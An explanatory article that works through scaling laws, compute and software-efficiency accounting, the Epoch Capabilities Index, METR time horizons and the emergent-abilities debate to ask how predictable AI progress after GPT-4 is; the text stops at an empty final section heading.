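# Is AI progress after GPT-4 predictable, and are its gains shifting from computing power to algorithms?

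## What are the two questions, and what does a reader need to know first?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It is a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues and can therefore answer questions, summarize documents and write code. These models had improved quickly in the years before, and people commonly attributed this to computing power. Each generation was larger than the last and took more chips and text to train.

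A month after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that he expected this to change. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) quoted him, via the news site TechCrunch, as saying it was "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that developers would improve them in other ways. Meyer noted that cost was a likely motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. Altman was talking about parameters, the adjustable numerical weights inside a model. The Decoder reported that he compared the race for more of them with the chip industry's race for clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s. Smartphone chips today are far more powerful than the processors of that period, although their clock speed is almost irrelevant.

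That comparison contains two separate claims, that chips kept getting better and that the reason they got better changed. People dispute the same two claims about AI after GPT-4. The first question is whether someone who knew the trends up to 2023 could have forecast what came next, and whether anyone can forecast progress now. The second is whether the gains still come mainly from more computing power or increasingly from better methods and data.

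Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A trend can continue steadily even when its main cause changes, as it did with chips. And even if computing power explained all the gains, forecasts could still be badly wrong, because forecasters would have to guess how much computing power people would buy.

### Four things one might predict

People who disagree about whether AI progress is predictable are often predicting different things. The narrowest target is training loss. A language model works in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 25%, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39; at 50% it would be about 0.69. Lower loss is better, and it falls smoothly as a model improves, which makes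 it convenient to forecast but a poor guide to what the model is useful for.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model can therefore improve for a long time while its score on a very hard or very easy benchmark stays the same.

Average performance across many tasks may rise exactly as predicted even if nobody can tell in advance which new tasks the next model will be able to do, such as finding a security hole in a real program.

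Dates are the hardest target to predict if they are derived from the others. Even a perfect formula for predicting loss from computing power would leave open the year in which someone pays for that computing power, and how useful a model with that loss would be in practice. A simpler method is to plot some score against release dates and extend the line. This is attractive because it needs no theory of what drives progress, but for the same reason it cannot be used to foresee when whatever drives progress is about to run out.

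### How developers train and run a model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes after. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

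Both stages consume training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making the model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

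6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model half that size with twice as many tokens needs exactly the same training compute. So Altman could be right that parameter counts would stop growing, and computing power could still be what matters. (The Decoder has since reported him saying, at Stanford, that the data clearly support continued scaling. That needn't be a reversal.)

The formula is approximate. It leaves out post-training and some of the computation that very long inputs require. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count. In practice, the bigger obstacle is that developers often don't publish the two numbers it uses.

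Running a finished model also takes compute. This inference compute is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, less than in training because the parameters no longer need adjusting. A 10,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes around 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so three billion such answers would use as much compute as pretraining. Developers can also increase inference compute by letting a model produce long stretches of intermediate reasoning before it answers.

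### Compute, methods, data

Developers can improve a model through hardware scaling, which means using more chips, better chips or longer training runs. They can also use a better method, as when the field switched from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that underlies today's language models. Or they can use better data, for instance by filtering out junk or generating practice material for the tasks they want the model to do.

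Data is easy to count twice because adding tokens raises training compute, since token count is a factor in the formula, and improving their quality lets a model reach the same level with less compute.

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI trends, defines software progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. This includes gains from both methods and better data. The field usually calls it "algorithmic progress", a term Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page also mentions. The name is unfortunate because, strictly speaking, algorithmic progress covers only methods, and how much of the fall comes from methods rather than data is in dispute.

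Researchers combine hardware and software progress into one measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software. If a new technique lets a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a model as good as one that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the run's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP relative to the old technique.

Suppose now that training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year, and 144x in two years. How much of that is due to each? A product has no natural shares, but its logarithm does, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

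ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.48 ≈ 1.39 + 1.10

Compute accounts for 1.39 / 2.48, or about 56%, of the growth, and software for the other 44%. These shares are the same whatever the base of the logarithm. A log scale is the natural choice here because a model tends to improve steadily with each further *multiplication* of compute.

The 3x is only an illustration, and the split is very sensitive to it. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2x to 50x. If compute still grows 4x a year, that interval puts software's share anywhere from 33% to 74%. Any claim that algorithms have or haven't overtaken hardware therefore depends on a rate of software progress that nobody knows well.

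The split also has a deeper problem. It assumes that a software improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and huge training runs. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the amount of compute used. In that case, part of the gain credited to software would never have appeared without the bigger training runs, so the gain can't be cleanly divided between software and compute.

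### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Effective compute is an input, so measuring how fast AI is progressing also requires a lasting measure of output. Individual benchmarks don't provide one, because models reach the top of most of them within a few years, sometimes within months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. If some models have scores on both an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others have scores on the medium one and a hard one, the overlap is enough to compare them all. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of this work.

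The statistical idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one number for capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

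| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same improvement can therefore raise the score from 25% to 72% on one benchmark but only from 39% to 59% on another. This makes headlines about a single benchmark hard to interpret.

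The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and scores other models relative to them. A score such as 160 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the S-curve having the right shape.

The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, yet when Ho and colleagues plotted their capability estimates against time, the frontier rose in roughly a straight line. This is evidence of a regular trend, but it doesn't show what causes it.

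In November 2026 Epoch changed how it computes the index. The 2025 paper used least squares, which finds the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. Its error bars showed how far a model's score could move before the fit became 5% worse, which doesn't correspond to any stated probability. The new method is Bayesian. It estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model's ECI is now the average of its range, published with a 90% credible interval. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, who wrote the report on the change, gave better-justified uncertainty as a reason for it, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The two anchor models' scores are fixed and so have no uncertainty, which means every other interval describes a position relative to them. Scores can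 change whenever Epoch adds data, even for old models, so it's safest to compare figures from the same edition.

The weak point is the assumption that capability is one number. Ho and colleagues say it isn't, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The order of the top models also depends on which benchmarks are counted. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. Models with high scores can still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

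### The METR time horizon

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more tangible unit, human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take.

METR starts with mostly software and research tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. It pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no record. The model being tested then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page explains, METR then fits an S-curve relating the model's chance of success to human time on a log scale, and finds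 the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A hypothetical model might have a horizon of 4 hours and log-odds of success that fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. It would succeed on about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, would be only about 48 minutes.

People often misread this metric, and METR (2026) published a list of corrections. The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Models usually finish much faster, so the horizon doesn't show how long an AI can work unattended. A 4-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can be given any task under 4 hours, because a 50% success rate is too low to be useful for many tasks. The figure depends heavily on the kind of work. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.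 The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide because the test suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR (2026) moved to a new suite in January, its estimates for the 14 models it re-tested shifted, mostly within the old intervals.

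METR's charts use a log scale, so every tenfold increase looks like an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that these steps are equally hard, and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some stretches of fast growth on the chart may partly reflect models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

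The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in (log) time horizons, and when Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely on tasks with clear scoring rules. Developers can train their models on such tasks, so both measures could overstate progress together. Better tests are also hard to find. METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

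In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real work is messier than the benchmarks, that AI can handle only far shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap widens every month. METR's own researcher had already listed messiness and missing context among the ways its tasks differ from real jobs. The size of the gap is still in dispute, as is whether it is growing.

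## How well does training compute predict a model's loss?

Researchers can predict training loss better than anything else about a future model. They fit formulas called scaling laws to many small training runs, then extend them to a run too expensive to try out first. Most of these formulas are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor, so they appear as straight lines on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

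### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other factors weren't the bottleneck. With a well-chosen model size, the law for compute was

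loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much compute therefore multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Other design choices mattered surprisingly little. When the team changed the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, loss changed by only a few percent.

The law also implied how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the amount of data only as compute^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

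Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this balance was wrong. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine amounts of compute and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't make use of the data and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the runs. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

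"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its scaling predictions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Almost all of this gain was software progress, since the compute was the same.

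Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then fixed one suspected problem after another:

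| Setup | Best model size grows as compute to the power of |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The first value is above Kaplan's published 0.73 because the published figure already included a correction for batch size, the amount of data processed per update.)

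The learning-rate schedule mattered little. The larger errors came from the small models. Kaplan's team left the last layer out of its compute count, which hardly changes the total for a big network but misses most of the compute of a tiny one. The team also gave every model the same warmup, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. This warmup was so long that small models needed extra tokens just to get through it. That exaggerated how much data small models need, so data seemed to matter less as models grew.

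In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the line that gave the wrong exponent had an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit), slightly higher than the 0.997 for the line that gave the right one. A close fit to small runs is therefore poor evidence that the exponent is right.

### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

The single formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' third method is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

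Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because many different words can reasonably follow a phrase like "She walked into the". A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on finite data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

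For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now suppose a developer has ten times the compute and splits it evenly. Both N and D grow by √10, or about 3.16:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
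| 10x | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100x | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by about 0.07, and the second by about 0.05. A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 14.4%, and one with a loss of 1.86 gives it 15.5%.

These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula fitted those runs badly. One cause was that the exponent b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was that the optimization program used to find the constants had stopped too early, which the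 original team confirmed. Stopping early also made the reported uncertainty far too small, since a confidence interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With the unrounded constants, the first tenfold increase in compute in the table lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a reduction about a quarter smaller than the published formula predicts. The two formulas diverge more as compute grows, and at 100 times the compute the published formula predicts a loss slightly below the minimum that the corrected formula allows for any model.

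The corrected constants support the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio themselves, although their published constants implied about 70 at Chinchilla's scale. Training on about 20 minimizes loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers deliberately train a small model on far more data because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

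### Predicting a run before it finishes

These fits were all made after the models had been trained. A stronger test is to predict a large model's loss before it has been trained, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early case. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It fitted a power law with a minimum loss, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and a, b and c are fitted constants. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the final loss, without looking at any partial results from the run, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the fitted curve.

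Predicting loss accurately across a factor of 10,000 in compute is impressive, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the result. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives neither GPT-4's training compute nor the constants in the fitted equation, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also predicted loss on its own internal code, which it chose because the dataset was large and GPT-4 hadn't trained on it. And a company is more likely to publish a forecast that worked than one that didn't.

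Newer open evidence comes from Delphi, a set of 88 runs that share one training recipe, built by Marin, an open project for training language models. Forecasts were fitted to 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tested on the other seven, the largest of which used 10²³ FLOP, 333 times as much as the largest fitting run. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Marin team's own forecast missed the loss of the test runs by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The Chinchilla error is about twice the drop in loss from tenfold compute in the table above, though this comparison is rough because the losses come from different text. *Meta Models* reduced the average error to 0.009 by using a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla fit, but its error still rose from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

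Training compute can also predict loss outside language modeling. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for particle physics data that predicted the losses of five later models to within 1%, though those models used up to 113 times as much compute as any run used to fit the law.

Compute can predict loss very accurately, but the accuracy depends heavily on the forecaster's choices. One choice is whether to include a minimum loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws to the five smallest models of Pythia, a public series, and extended them to the larger ones. A power law with no minimum predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model, which was less than nine times the size of the largest model in the fit. Another choice is the form of the equation. In *Skaling* (2026), Chinchilla's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in one large set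 of runs, and a newer formula explained 99.8%. But when they were fitted to only a reduced set of those runs, Chinchilla's error on the most distant runs was about six times the newer formula's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and concluded that such choices can change a study's findings and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

### Where the laws stop applying

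A scaling law applies to models that share a network design, training method and data source. Its constants also depend on details such as how the text is divided into tokens, so losses from different developers usually aren't comparable. A better method can lower the whole curve, and a new architecture may change its slope. The old law can't predict either change, so an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss is weak evidence about models trained by methods that OpenAI hadn't yet invented.

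The formula also assumes that every token is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web dataset and on computer code, and found nearly the same balance between parameters and tokens. But almost all of their data was new to the model, so the formula doesn't cover a developer who has run out of text and has to reuse it.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their power law had to fail at some point, because it heads towards zero loss, which is impossible when text is partly unpredictable. They also found that their compute and data laws contradicted each other at large enough scale. Their recipe added data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed for that many tokens. The two predictions met at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that this point could be off by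 a factor of ten in either direction.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line of best results at each level of compute curved slightly on their logarithmic charts, so projections from the smallest models differed from those from the largest. They left the curve out of their analysis and warned that their recommended models might still be too big.

Sometimes the curve bends sharply. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for this. With a single bend it is

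y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

In this formula, y is the measure of performance, x is whatever the developer scales up, and a is the limit that y approaches. When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The curve bends around d, and f controls how gradual the bend is. Each additional bend adds another bracket to the formula.

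A formula with enough bends can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit doesn't show that the formula can predict new results. On a collection of 20 language tests, the formula predicted points left out of the fit better than four older formulas in 75% of cases. None of the older formulas was the most accurate in more than 10% of cases.

The paper is more pessimistic about predicting a bend before reaching it. The researchers trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if their data included runs past the bend, with at least 720 examples.

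Loss on the kind of text a model trained on usually has no such sharp bends, though Caballero and colleagues add "not always". The successful prediction of GPT-4's loss is evidence that there was no bend between its small test models and the full run. But the small runs could not have ruled one out beforehand, and today's runs can't rule one out over the next factor of 10,000 in compute. A good theory of why the power laws hold would help. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive one for a toy model that predicts each word from the one before, using the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare. They describe explanations from first principles as limited even in simple settings.

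### Are the returns any good?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws, usually cited as the reason to build ever larger models, show that loss falls predictably but slowly as compute grows. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss requires 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Cutting loss by 11% every year would require ten times more compute each year. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing compute. By Ord's figures, the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times more compute, an increase that people would expect to bring a visible improvement in most other fields.

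Better algorithms don't change this, in his view. Suppose a new method triples the effective compute of every training run. In Kaplan's law, 3C then takes the place of C:

(3C)^(−0.05) = 3^(−0.05) × C^(−0.05) ≈ 0.95 × C^(−0.05)

Efficiency gains change the curve's constant factor but not its exponent. Loss is 5% lower at every level of compute, but halving it again still takes a million times as much compute.

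Ord's algebra is right if a method helps small and large runs equally, but it's less clear that this should worry anyone about the pace of progress. A constant that improves threefold every year is also an exponentially growing input, and it doesn't require a data center three times larger. If effective compute grew 12x a year, the million-fold increase would take under six years. Ord says AI companies were still impressed because they had a lot of room to increase spending, and because the prize might be worth it even at terrible rates of return. His argument is mainly about cost. It implies that progress will slow if spending and efficiency stop growing exponentially, but he gives no date for that.

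The million-fold figure also depends on measuring the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the removable part could be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might be a big improvement in quality. The returns look much better by this measure. Under the published formula, halving the removable part of Chinchilla's loss takes about 100 times as much compute, and under the corrected formula it takes about 50 times as much.

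A small difference in loss can matter a lot in practice. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 to 0.06 lower than Gopher's, depending on the constants used, a difference of at most 3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in usefulness because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model is useful. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%, average loss falls by only ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045, which would hardly show on a chart. A model could achieve the same drop by getting very slightly better at guessing commas, and nobody can tell from a scaling law which improvement will produce the drop.

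## Can benchmark scores and new abilities be predicted too?

To predict a benchmark score from training compute, a forecaster needs a scaling law for loss and also has to know how many more questions a model will get right when its loss falls. The relationship between loss and score is much less regular than the one between compute and loss, and it differs from one benchmark to the next.

### From loss to score

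The usual method has two stages. Forecasters first use a scaling law to predict loss from compute, often the loss on the benchmark's own correct answers rather than on general text. They then turn the predicted loss into a score, using an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score from pure guessing, and a is the difference between b and the best possible score. L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway up the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is.

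The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same error in predicted loss can shift the score slightly or substantially. Suppose b = 0, a = 1, k = 10 and L₀ = 1. If the predicted loss is 1.50 and the actual loss is 1.45, the score is 1.1% instead of 0.7%. If the predicted loss is 1.00 and the actual loss is 0.95, the score is 62% instead of 50%. Because the curve starts flat, a forecaster whose small models all score close to zero can't tell where the steep part begins.

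A direct fit leaves out loss and relates the score to compute in one step. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer marks by running the model's code. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are fitted constants. According to the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI recorded its prediction before training finished, and the prediction was accurate.

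This was a narrower test than forecasting the whole benchmark. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its chart covers only the third easiest group. OpenAI reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Very hard problems are difficult to fit with this kind of formula because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a small model never solves a problem.

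The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet, including how it turned out, and has to judge whether the bet was a good idea given the odds. The task came from a contest for finding tasks on which larger models do worse, and OpenAI's earlier models got worse at it as they grew. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

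### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and then scores rose sharply. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, models with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better.

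In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the scoring rules. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

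| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. The jump looks even sharper on tests with few questions. On a 100-question test, a model with 60% per-token accuracy would score exactly zero more often than not.

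Schaeffer and his coauthors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

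The argument also explains why OpenAI used logarithms for HumanEval. Since ln(p¹⁰) = 10 × ln p, the score follows a power law on this scale whenever per-token accuracy does, with the same exponent. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(score), which is equivalent to taking the square root of the score. A model that starts at 0.1% then goes to 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. A chart of these scores would look like a sudden takeoff, even though they follow the same power law throughout.

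This explains many of the jumps well, but it doesn't make them easy to predict. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The jump in usefulness is then real, even if accuracy on each step improved smoothly. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to know how fast p will rise on that task and how many steps have to go right. At p = 95%, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time and a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time. These figures also assume that mistakes are independent, but in practice one early error can ruin everything after it, and some models correct their own errors.

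Some jumps also appear where partial credit isn't the issue. Wei and his coauthors had already considered harsh metrics an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, that models scored no better than chance on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics.

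In later work, Schaeffer and another group of coauthors described a further problem with multiple-choice tests. Whether a model gets a question right depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If it gives the right option 30% and the highest-rated wrong option 31%, it gets no credit. Shifting one point from that wrong option to the right one would give it full credit, but if the right option rose to 35% and the wrong one to 36%, it would still get none. A scaling law for the probability of the right answer doesn't predict the probabilities of the wrong ones, which can change erratically as models grow.

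### How large are the errors?

In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI measured how accurately benchmark scores can be forecast from training compute. He used models with eleven architectures, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. When he extrapolated by a factor of ten in compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. His forecasts for individual BIG-bench tasks were off by 18 points.

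An average is easier to predict because one task's early jump can cancel out another's late one. But a person deciding whether to use a model usually cares about a particular task, and with an 18-point error, a model predicted to score 50% on that task would actually score 32% or 68%. Owen's predictions for single tasks were still clearly better than chance.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto took a cheaper approach the same year in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected benchmark results for about 100 public models instead of training their own, and found that three underlying numbers per model explained about 97% of the variation. They assumed that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that within a family, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Using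 weaker models, they could then predict the S-curves that several supposedly emergent abilities followed. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, from its results on simpler benchmarks.

That is impressive, though predicting one score from a model's other scores is easier than predicting it from compute alone. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticize the method for fitting a separate coefficient to every combination of family and benchmark, which they say leads to a poor fit and weak predictions. They propose a rival method, but they agree with Ruan's team on the main point, that no single curve from compute to scores works for every model family.

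*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. Of 46 tasks from earlier scaling research, only 39% improved in the regular way that scaling laws assume. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or was too noisy to show a trend. Even measuring loss on a different validation text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

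### Newer methods

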